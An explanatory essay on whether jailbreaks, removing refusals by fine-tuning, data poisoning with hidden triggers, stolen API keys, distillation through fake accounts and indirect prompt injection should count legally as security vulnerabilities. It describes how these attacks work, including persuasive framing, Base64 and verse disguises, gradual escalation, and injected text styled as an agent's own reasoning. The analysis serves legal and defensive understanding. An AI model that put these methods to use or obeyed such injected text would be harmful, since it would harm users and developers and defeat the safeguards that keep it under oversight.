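# Attacks on the Safety and Access Controls of AI Systems, and Whether the Law Should Treat Them as Security Vulnerabilities

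## AI safeguards and the legal question they raise

On July 21, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. Its list of AI security vulnerabilities includes attacks "designed to circumvent or degrade the safety, alignment, or access control mechanisms" of an AI system. Alignment means making a system act as its developers intend. Including these attacks is open to dispute because they often steal no data, alter no stored records and take no service offline, and those harms have traditionally defined computer security. The argument for including them is that these mechanisms now keep some dangerous capabilities from the general public, and a person who defeats them gets something the developer deliberately withheld.

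The bill, S. 5061, is still before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker, *S. 5061 (119th)*.

### The layers around a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop an AI system from giving dangerous help or serving people it should not. Some safeguards are part of the model, some are in separate software around it, and some are decisions the developer makes about its customers.

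Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, show the layers clearly because they are one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, describes them as two configurations with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Fable 5 is available to anyone, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the same account on launch day. The arrangement has lasted, apart from a suspension that followed a US export order that June, and Anthropic kept it for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

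The safeguards restrict access to substantial cyberattack capabilities. In a test built on known flaws in the Firefox browser, the model without safeguards produced a full working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of the software, in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model Anthropic offers, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Fable 5 routes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so the gap between the two figures is a rough measure of what a person gains by getting past the safeguards. Both figures come from Anthropic, and they overstate what the model would do to a real browser because the test left out the sandbox, the isolation that normally contains such attacks.

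The innermost layer is safety training, which teaches a model to refuse certain requests. Before this training, a language model learns from an enormous body of text, including any dangerous material in it, and it keeps that knowledge afterward. Anthropic ran many of its chemical and biological weapons tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, without harmlessness training, and expects that version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the finished product. Safety training also may not cover every way of framing a request. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to the subject, points out that because a model's answers vary, a prompt that fails once may work when someone repeats it or changes a few words. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

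The next layer is the developer's instructions, usually a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the user's first message and that tells it how to behave. Developers like this layer because they can change it immediately, while retraining a model is slow. Anthropic's tests showed that the new model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and could improve in parts of child safety. The company addressed most of this by changing the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, and left fixes through training to future models. The system prompt is a weak barrier against a determined attacker because it is only more text for the model to weigh against what the user writes. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts and does not count a trick that reveals them as a cybersecurity risk.

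Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. A second language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden cyber exchanges, then on versions altered to resemble jailbreaks, then on attacks generated by Anthropic's automated testers. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user. Software developers who connect to the model directly receive a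 refusal and a reason for it, unless they have opted in to the same fallback.

The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, though on average only after 27 turns of work. That is a high catch rate for undisguised attacks, but it is little evidence of how well the classifiers catch disguised ones, because the benchmark measures skill at attacking software, not at evading detection.

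Classifiers with such coverage also block harmless work. Anthropic deliberately set them to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign, and made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It says that in more than 95% of sessions, no classifier triggers. Better classifiers would shrink the margin, but if they read only the conversation, they still could not check who is doing the work or with whose permission. Those facts distinguish a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own network, from a criminal who asks a model for the same things.

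Account and identity checks are meant to supply that missing information. They are a form of access control, which is a rule on who may use a system or one of its capabilities, and the means to enforce it. Project Glasswing is the strictest case. Security professionals who need less powerful help can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use Opus 4.8 for work that Fable 5 blocks. At the launch, Anthropic also planned a program for biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

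An attacker can therefore gain the same capability by jailbreaking Fable 5 to bypass its classifiers, improperly obtaining an account with access to Mythos 5, or stealing the weights. Stealing the weights is ordinary data theft, and Warner's bill lists model theft separately. The disputed clause is aimed at jailbreaks and improperly obtained accounts.

Monitoring, the last layer, works mostly after the fact. Some attackers split a task into many requests that are each innocent on their own, so the pattern is visible only across requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, and says it will use the data only for safety purposes. The company thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of forbidden requests. Its stated aim is to make the remaining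 ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, so the protection depends on how the company responds once a jailbreak succeeds.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security traditionally defines itself by three properties, and the bill's general definition of an AI security vulnerability refers to all of them.

Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, broke confidentiality on a large share of the web's servers. An attacker sent a server a short message while claiming it was much longer, and the server sent back up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords.

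Integrity means that nobody improperly alters data or systems. SQL injection is a familiar example of its failure. A vulnerable website pastes whatever a visitor types into a form straight into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change a grade or an account balance.

Availability means the service works when people need it. In the 1990s, an attacker could crash many computers with the "ping of death", a single network message larger than the rules allowed.

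One flaw can break confidentiality, integrity and availability at once. A flaw that lets an attacker run their own program on a server, for example, usually also lets them read its files, change them and shut the server down. Each property also depends on someone first deciding who may do what. A file is confidential because its owner has restricted who can read it, and security means enforcing that restriction.

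### How a software flaw is found, numbered and fixed

Log4Shell, one of the worst software flaws of recent years, followed the usual course, but faster. It was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep a log of events. Log4j treated certain strings of text as instructions to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker only had to get such a string into the log, for example by typing it into a chat window.

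A researcher at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and privately reported it in November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix the problem. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, to keep the maker from ignoring the report.

The flaw then received an identifier, CVE-2021-44228. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that warnings, scanning tools and repairs can all refer to the same flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the list, and several hundred organizations, many of them software makers, assign the identifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability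 Database (NVD), which adds analysis to the list's records, such as which versions of a product have the flaw.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how badly the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends on factors such as whether the attack works over the internet or only from inside the building, and whether the attacker needs an account. Log4Shell scored 10. A flaw that damages none of the three properties scores 0, however easy it is to exploit, so the traditional definition of a vulnerability is built into the score.

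Apache released a fix in December 2021, at about the time the details became public and attacks spread. The fix was incomplete in some configurations. That gap received its own CVE number, and Apache closed it with another release within days. Most of the remaining work fell to users, who had to find and replace every copy of Log4j in their systems.

### What legal treatment as a vulnerability can mean

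A law that treats a flaw as a vulnerability may do no more than have it recorded and tracked, as software vulnerabilities are in CVE and NVD. Warner's bill does mainly this for AI. It would direct NIST and CISA to bring AI security vulnerabilities into their existing processes as far as practicable, and set up a database of incidents that companies, researchers and others report voluntarily. The U.S. Senate text does not require developers to fix jailbreaks or make it an offense to use them. Its fines, which start at $100,000 a day, are for releasing a highly capable model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it.

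A law can also require the developer to fix or report the flaw. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to handle vulnerabilities in their products and report those that attackers are exploiting. Meeting these duties costs money, so developers have good reason to care which flaws legally count as vulnerabilities.

The law can also punish the person who exploits the flaw. The main US federal statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization in a range of circumstances. The concept of a vulnerability hardly matters here, because a prosecutor does not need to show that the computer had a defect. Logging in with a stolen password can be enough.

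A legal system can record flaws, impose duties on developers or punish attackers without doing the other two. Apache had no legal duty to fix Log4Shell just because the flaw was given a CVE number, and a researcher who tested it on her own machine broke no law. Someone who logs in with a stolen password commits a crime, although the act has no CVE entry and there is no code to patch. Similarly, a person can support a public register of jailbreaks but oppose prosecuting the people who find them, or want developers held responsible for weak safeguards without punishing users who defeat them.

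Warner's package would record weaknesses in AI safeguards under one bill and prohibit tools for circumventing them under another. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) announced the second bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as the first. It deals with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and among other things it would prohibit software designed to circumvent AI safety controls. If both bills passed as described, a tool for getting past a safeguard could be illegal, while the weakness it exploits might only be recorded in a federal database.

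## How safeguards are bypassed, weakened or entered under false credentials

An attacker can try to obtain what a developer has withheld in three ways. In circumvention, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and looks for an input that the safeguards wrongly allow. In degradation, the attacker alters the model or its training data so that it stops refusing even undisguised requests. In an attack on access control, the attacker misrepresents who is making the request.

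Warner's bill puts bypassing safeguards, weakening them and entering under false credentials into one clause, but their effects on a system are very different. A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, so the next user notices nothing. A model whose safeguards have been weakened can misbehave for anyone who uses that copy. A stolen account gives an unauthorized person normal access until somebody cancels it.

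### Inputs that the safeguards misjudge

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. Its attacker has only a chat window, with no access to the weights, the training data or the system prompt, and rewrites a refused request until the model answers it. Researchers still start from this explanation, although GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the models tested, are obsolete.

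"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one weakness competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. Some attacks tell the model to begin its answer eagerly and agreeably, which looks like the kind of harmless instruction developers train models to follow. After such an opening, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation, based on the text the model learned from. Other attacks set style rules that forbid the phrases refusals normally contain.

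Wei and colleagues tested whether the collision made the attacks succeed. When they replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. When they reversed the style rules, no request in their set got a forbidden answer. The attacks therefore did not succeed merely because the prompts were long or strange. The tests observed only behavior, so they do not show what happens inside the model.

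Attackers can exploit the same conflict by inventing a purpose for a request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts requests disguised as education or research in this category, because the framing strengthens the model's tendency to help. The Indian Express describes how researchers at the University of Technology Sydney called a task a simulation and got a commercial model to produce a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with visuals and posts tailored to each platform.

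The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Safety training uses far fewer examples than the text a model first learns from, so the model can handle many kinds of input that its safety training never covered. Wei and colleagues showed this with requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Large models learn to follow instructions in Base64 from their training text, but the safety examples probably contained almost nothing like it. Developers do not publish those examples, so outsiders cannot confirm this. Ciphers, translations and unusual output formats work for the same reason.

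Poetry is harder to screen out than encoded text, which is conspicuous. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, thinks nearly any change of style would work. If he is right, developers cannot fix the problem by training on a list of styles, because no list could cover them all. Attackers can also combine disguises, on the idea that techniques a model resists individually may succeed together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports that evidence from such compound attacks supports the mismatch explanation.

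Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not by itself fix this, because the conflict of objectives is part of how developers train models, and a more capable model can understand more kinds of disguised requests. They concluded that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The same applies to classifiers, since a small classifier that cannot decode a message will miss a request that the large model behind it decodes easily. A detector that reads the model's internal activity, like the probe in Fable 5, should do better in principle, because the model has by then decoded the message.

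Attackers can also split a harmful task into requests that look innocent on their own and need no disguise. Breaking into a company's network involves finding out which machines respond, checking whether a password works and sorting through large files, all of which system administrators do every week. A model that helps with each step has arguably not misjudged any of them. The harm comes from combining the steps, which the attacker does elsewhere. This used to take considerable skill, because dividing an attack into innocent parts and putting the results back together requires knowing how the attack works. The skill required is now falling. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, points to freely downloadable agent software that automates each step of an intrusion.

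In Crescendo, a technique Microsoft described in 2024, the user starts with ordinary questions and moves toward the forbidden subject in small steps within one conversation, so that each request looks like a modest extension of the model's last reply. According to Kumari, Microsoft found that this could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A classifier that reads the whole conversation, not just the latest message, has a better chance of detecting this attack than one split across conversations.

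Some successful "bypasses" are closer to disagreements about what a model should allow. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defenses, and The Indian Express reported that the loophole was still open weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it. Closing it would also have hampered people who test networks for a living. The loophole could be a flaw in the safeguard or a tradeoff the company chose, depending on what the safeguard was supposed to stop.

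### Changing the model

Safety training adjusts the weights of a model that already has dangerous knowledge, and further training can reverse those adjustments. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. Companies use it to teach a model their house style or trade vocabulary, but an attacker can use it to train the model to comply with harmful requests. The model then refuses less often but keeps the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning can even weaken refusals by accident, when training a model heavily to follow instructions in one narrow task makes it more compliant in general.

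Where fine-tuning happens matters a great deal. Some developers offer it as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private variant on its own servers, and the customer sends requests to that variant without ever holding the weights. The developer can inspect the examples, test the variant before switching it on, apply the usual classifiers and monitoring, and delete the variant if something looks wrong. An attacker therefore has to find training examples that look harmless but still weaken the model's refusals, which is much like finding a jailbreak. An attacker who succeeds gets one altered variant on the developer's servers, while everyone else keeps using the original.

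None of those checks exists for an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Users can train it on anything, and no one reviews the examples. The developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring are also missing, because they run on the developer's servers. The refusals trained into the weights may be the only safeguard left, and removing them has become easy. The Indian Express describes a method called Heretic that essentially reverses the safety training with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the paper that this was very complicated a year earlier and that a person could now do it from a phone. His company sells protection against such attacks, so he has a reason to stress how easy they are, but the method is public and anyone can check.

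A model stripped of its refusals will answer questions on any topic, but the danger is limited by the information it can provide, so a weak model poses less risk. The concern grows as downloadable models improve, since a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. This form of degradation is also the hardest to fit into a law about security vulnerabilities, because a person who alters a private copy does not break into anyone else's computer.

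An attacker can weaken a model's safeguards remotely by poisoning its training data. The attacker plants material where a developer is likely to collect it, for example on public web pages, in a shared dataset or in the ratings users give to answers, and the developer unknowingly trains on it. The attacker may want to weaken refusals generally, or to create a hidden trigger, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears and then stops refusing. A trigger is difficult to find by testing because the testers do not know which phrase to try. If the poisoned model goes into service, every customer gets it, whereas a customer who misuses a fine-tuning service weakens only a private version.

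Any round of training is an opportunity for this kind of attack. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, says that a model is most vulnerable while a business is retraining it, but does not explain why. One plausible reason is that new training can make a model accept requests it used to refuse, even when no attacker is involved, so a developer has to repeat its safety tests after each change.

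### Using someone else's access

Software that uses a commercial model identifies itself with an API key, a long secret string tied to a customer's account. The service cannot tell who is using the key, so it treats anyone who holds it as the customer.

According to Anthropic's threat report, suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and extorting the owners, took AI keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. One operator had a separate system for finding credentials of all kinds, which downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there.

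The model and its classifiers treat requests made with a stolen API key the same way as the owner's requests. The thief's traffic appears to come from a legitimate business, which also gets the bill. The thief still needs a jailbreak to get answers that the safeguards block. The group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 alledgedly used both stolen credentials and ways around the safeguards, which led to a lawsuit.

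This changes when a developer gives some customers more access than others. A thief with a Project Glasswing partner's key would need no jailbreak to get cyber help that Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its report, a case of copying, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That is reassuring about the period up to August 2026, but the report covers only selected operations that the company detected, so it would not include a thief who avoided detection.

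An attacker can also open a new account under a false identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the routes most often abused for this are educational accounts, security research programs and startup programs, and the company has tightened its checks on all three. Sending forged papers to a verification program is an attack on access control, whereas falsely telling the model in a conversation that one is a penetration tester is attempted circumvention, because the model has to assess the claim. If the forgery works, a person or an automated check has already accepted the false identity, so the model doesn't have to assess it.

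### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known abuse of accounts has a commercial aim, which is to copy a model by distillation, or training one model on another's answers. It is normal for developers to distill their own models into small, cheap versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. Without stealing the weights, the copier collects enough answers to train its own model to behave similarly in the areas it cares about, often programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

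Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to reach it through somebody else's account. Resellers run networks of false accounts and spread the traffic across Anthropic's service and the cloud platforms that offer Claude. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, which mixed copying requests with unrelated customers' requests to make them harder to spot. OpenAI described similar routes in a letter of February 12, 2026 to a House committee on competition with China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter on "third-party routers" and networks of unauthorized resellers.

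The counts below come from Anthropic, which published the first set in February 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports the figure Anthropic gave two senators in a letter that June, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports the counts from the company's September threat report. An exchange is one request and its answer.

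| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | up to February 2026 | over 13 million | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | up to February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek | up to February 2026 | over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million | eWeek |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Infobae |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Infobae |
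| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Infobae |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | June to July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Infobae |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. DeepSeek's figure for two weeks in July is about eighty times its total in the February report. DeepSeek may have copied far more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, but the figures don't show which.

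Someone copying a model can spread the work thinly across many accounts. The February campaigns used about 24,000 accounts, averaging fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. Alibaba's operation used each account more heavily. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts its peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or some 850 per account per day, a rate that suggests automation.

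All of these claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for the chip export controls it supports. But its evidence for who was responsible is fairly specific. In February it cited network addresses, shared payment methods, and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms.

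The US government has since backed the general charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says that copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share each one among a team of developers. The advisory is not reliable in every detail. It lists models that it says DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until the end of September 2025. The advisory also claims that copying is the core of these companies' AI development. Exchange counts alone cannot support that claim, because they do not show how much the copying contributed to the resulting models.

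Most of the requests are harmless individually. Anthropic's sample prompt asks only for careful data analysis, and refusing it would make no sense because the company would gladly answer the same question from an ordinary paying customer. Anthropic objects to who is asking and how they plan to use the answers. Only the pattern across accounts reveals this, with tens of thousands of near-identical requests aimed at one narrow skill.

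Some copiers also had to defeat a safeguard inside the model. Developers usually hide a model's raw reasoning, the working it produces before its answer, partly because it makes excellent training material. Infobae reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and that Moonshot got at it by replaying material from one session in another. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes research on a similar weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were sending customers the hidden reasoning encrypted, and each company used the same key for every model in its family. The researchers took a strong model's encrypted reasoning, fed it to a weaker model from the same family and jailbroke the weaker one into writing it out. They reported this to the companies, and afterward the attack no longer worked. The shared key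 was an ordinary software design mistake, but the attack also needed a jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that copying its models is unsafe because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and because anyone can remove more of them if the copier publishes the weights. The initial loss of safeguards is plausible, since a laboratory that trains on Claude's programming answers gets programming skill but few examples of refusal. It is not inevitable, because the laboratory can add its own safety training. Some evidence also suggests that strong safeguards lead copiers to target other models. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, found its defenses too hard to defeat and turned to the older Opus 4.6.

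### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections differ most clearly in who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer's rules, while in an indirect prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding instructions in something the AI system will read on the user's behalf. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and the techniques do overlap.

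An AI assistant might read a user's email and send replies for her. If she talks it into writing a threatening letter that it is meant to refuse, she has jailbroken it and got what she wanted. If a stranger sends her a message with hidden text that makes the assistant forward her bank statements to him, she is the victim, and she may not find out for weeks. In that case the assistant may not have broken any rule about dangerous content, since forwarding bank statements is acceptable when their owner asks for it.

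Official usage does not always follow this test. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that MiniMax used "prompt injections" to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, believe it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax was the user and was working against the developer, so the episode counts as a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. Programmers have dependable ways to keep data and commands apart in a database, but a language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's words, web pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. Special markers label the parts, and the model learns in training to treat the parts differently, but nothing enforces this.

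Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarizes, suggests that models often rely more on a passage's style than on its label, so they tend to mistake outside text for their own reasoning if it is written in the same style. When the researchers rewrote such passages in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%. One of the models that showed the effect was gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, and the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. If the mechanism is right, it explains why the same trick works for a user who types counterfeit reasoning into a chat and for an outsider who leaves it on a web page.

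An attacker can combine an injection with a jailbreak. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can read files and run commands, to fix a fault in a free software package. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the package's documentation to collect the passwords on the programmer's machine and send them elsewhere. This is an injection because it turns the agent against the person it is working for. The agent might still refuse, since its developer trained it not to help anyone steal passwords. So the attacker also uses a jailbreaking technique, writing the hidden passage to resemble the agent's own reasoning and including an invented exception to the developer's rules. If this works, the passage overrides both the programmer's request and the developer's safeguard. Checking identities would not prevent the attack, because the request came from the programmer's own account.

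## Whether bypassing a safeguard breaches confidentiality, integrity or availability

Warner's bill defines an AI security vulnerability in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so its clause on safety mechanisms fits that definition only if defeating a safeguard breaches one of the three. Such a breach is easy to show for some attacks but much harder to show for an ordinary jailbreak.

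The definitions in the U.S. Senate text do not explain the three properties. Federal law does define them, for the security of government agencies' own information, in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code. According to govinfo's *Title 44*, information security means protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction that nobody authorized. The purpose is to provide:

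- integrity, which means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and includes "nonrepudiation and authenticity";
- confidentiality, which means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and includes protecting privacy and proprietary information;
- availability, which means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

Nonrepudiation means that people cannot credibly deny sending a message they sent. All three definitions are about information, and those of integrity and confidentiality also depend on permission, since they refer to "improper" modification and "authorized" restrictions. A jailbreak looks a lot like unauthorized use, which the statute lists among the things to prevent. But the purpose of preventing unauthorized use is to protect the three properties, so use that harms none of them does not fit the definition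 well.

The same section defines an "incident" more broadly. An event counts if it endangers one of the three properties without lawful authority or if it violates an acceptable use policy. A federal employee who jailbroke an agency's chatbot against the agency's rules could therefore cause an incident without breaching confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### Six cases

| Case | Target | Who is harmed | Property breached | Permission |
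|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for weapons instructions | Refusals and classifiers of a hosted model | Possible victims of the weapon | None clearly; integrity or confidentiality on a broad reading | User may use the model but not obtain this answer |
| Hidden instruction makes an assistant leak email | The assistant's handling of outside text | The assistant's user | Confidentiality | User has permission, attacker has none |
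| Extraction of a system prompt | Instructions from the developer or the maker of an app | Whoever wrote the prompt, if it was secret | Confidentiality, if the prompt was secret | User may chat but not read the prompt |
| Use of a stolen key | The check on who is a customer | The customer, who gets the bill, and the developer | Confidentiality, and the authenticity part of integrity | None |
| Refusals removed from a downloaded model | The person's own copy | Possibly strangers, later | None | Yes, if the license allows changes |
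| Input that makes a model refuse legitimate requests | The service that other people receive | Those people | Availability | None, if an outsider planted the input |

The stolen key is the most conventional case because the thief has no permission at all. Using the key defeats a restriction on access. It is also a failure of authenticity, because the thief's requests look like the customer's. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalog of attacks on AI systems, leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI, presumably including those that use stolen keys, to ordinary cybersecurity catalogs.

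A person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model modifies it but commits no breach, because the copy is theirs to change. An intruder who made the same modification on a developer's server would clearly breach the model's integrity. The statute's word "improper" distinguishes the two cases, because whether a modification is improper depends on whose model it is.

An attacker who wants a model to refuse other people's legitimate requests has to get text into their sessions, since typing it into the attacker's own chat blocks only the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues describe availability attacks of this kind. In one, planted text tells a model it may not use its search tool. In another, it makes the model begin each sentence with a marker that means the text has ended, so the user gets an empty reply. When a safeguard fails by blocking too little, no user loses access to anything,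 so availability does not describe the failure.

The email case is simple too, because the mailbox's owner loses confidentiality. In a worse version, the hidden text makes the assistant send the malicious message to everyone in the contact list, so it spreads like a worm. This also breaches authenticity, because the messages go out in the user's name although she never wrote them.

Extracting a system prompt breaches confidentiality only if someone was keeping the prompt secret. Companies that build products on a commercial model often treat their prompts as trade secrets, but these can be easy to extract. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of requests, such as asking the model to repeat the whole conversation, recovered more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. Using the same requests to extract a prompt that Anthropic has already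 published does not breach confidentiality.

Models sometimes invent the system prompt they appear to leak. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from a group that CISA sponsors to handle reports of software flaws, described two jailbreaks that worked on most of the big chatbots with almost the same wording. One of them got a model to imagine a scene, then another scene inside it in which the model had no safeguards. The example sent to DeepSeek apparently contained what looked like a system prompt and internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that its model had made these up, so no information had leaked, and it considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The notice records DeepSeek as "not affected", although it also lists DeepSeek among the services on which the jailbreak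 works. DeepSeek's reasoning implies that leaking a prompt could be a vulnerability while ignoring the safeguards is not.

### The argument from integrity

The best reply to DeepSeek is that a jailbreak breaches integrity. The owner of an AI system decides how it should behave and builds refusals, instructions and classifiers to enforce that. An attacker who writes an input to make the system behave differently, and succeeds, has more control than the owner over what the system does during that conversation. On this view, integrity means being able to rely on a system, and changing a stored record is only one way to destroy that reliability.

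In NIST's catalog, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interfering with a generative AI system "to force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. Refusing to help with weapons is one of the intended objectives of a model like Fable 5, so a jailbreak that gets it to help closely fits the definition.

The objection to calling a jailbreak a breach of integrity is that the attacker altered nothing. The federal definition requires information to have been modified or destroyed, and a jailbreak leaves the weights, the system prompt, the classifiers and every stored record unchanged. The model also worked as built, taking in text and calculating a likely continuation. Its developers hoped the calculation would end in a refusal, but there was no fixed rule for the attacker to break. The explanation of jailbreaks by Wei and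 colleagues supports this objection, since it traces them to conflicts that ordinary training creates.

The integrity argument may also cover too much. If any departure from the owner's intentions counts, a model also loses its integrity when it invents a court case for a lawyer. NIST's catalog excludes such errors by covering only failures that an attacker causes. But then the same weapons instructions are a breach if someone tricks the model into giving them, and not if the model gives them to a student who simply asked. The federal definition of integrity differs from NIST's because it doesn't require an attacker, so an accidental deletion damages a database's integrity as much as a malicious one.

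In slides from 2025, Vassilev, the catalog's lead author, summarizes integrity violations as causing "incorrect model output". That description would fit a jailbreak less well, because the attacker usually wants a correct answer, such as weapons instructions that work.

### Testing both sides against SQL injection

SQL injection is universally accepted as a security breach, even though a visitor types into a text box the website provides, the database runs the resulting command as designed, and the website's code is unchanged.

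A system can have a vulnerability even if it processed its input as built. Most software flaws involve a program doing exactly what its code tells it to do, when the programmer wanted something else. Showing that an attack altered nothing rules out only a breach of integrity. An SQL injection that copies a table of passwords alters nothing, but it still breaches confidentiality.

The comparison also weakens the integrity argument. Security specialists classify an SQL injection by what the command did, not by whether it made a website behave in a way its owner never intended. Changing a grade breaches integrity, reading a stranger's record breaches confidentiality, and deleting the whole database breaches both integrity and availability. The same method would classify a jailbreak by what it did beyond getting past the safeguard. If it only produced a page of text for the person who asked for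 it, it changed no records.

Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions*, an undergraduate essay on hacking law, cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that SQL injection is unauthorized because it runs contrary to the software's intended function. A jailbreak also runs contrary to an intended function, but Kerr's test helps decide whether an act was authorized, which is a question for computer crime law. An unauthorized act need not breach any particular one of the three properties.

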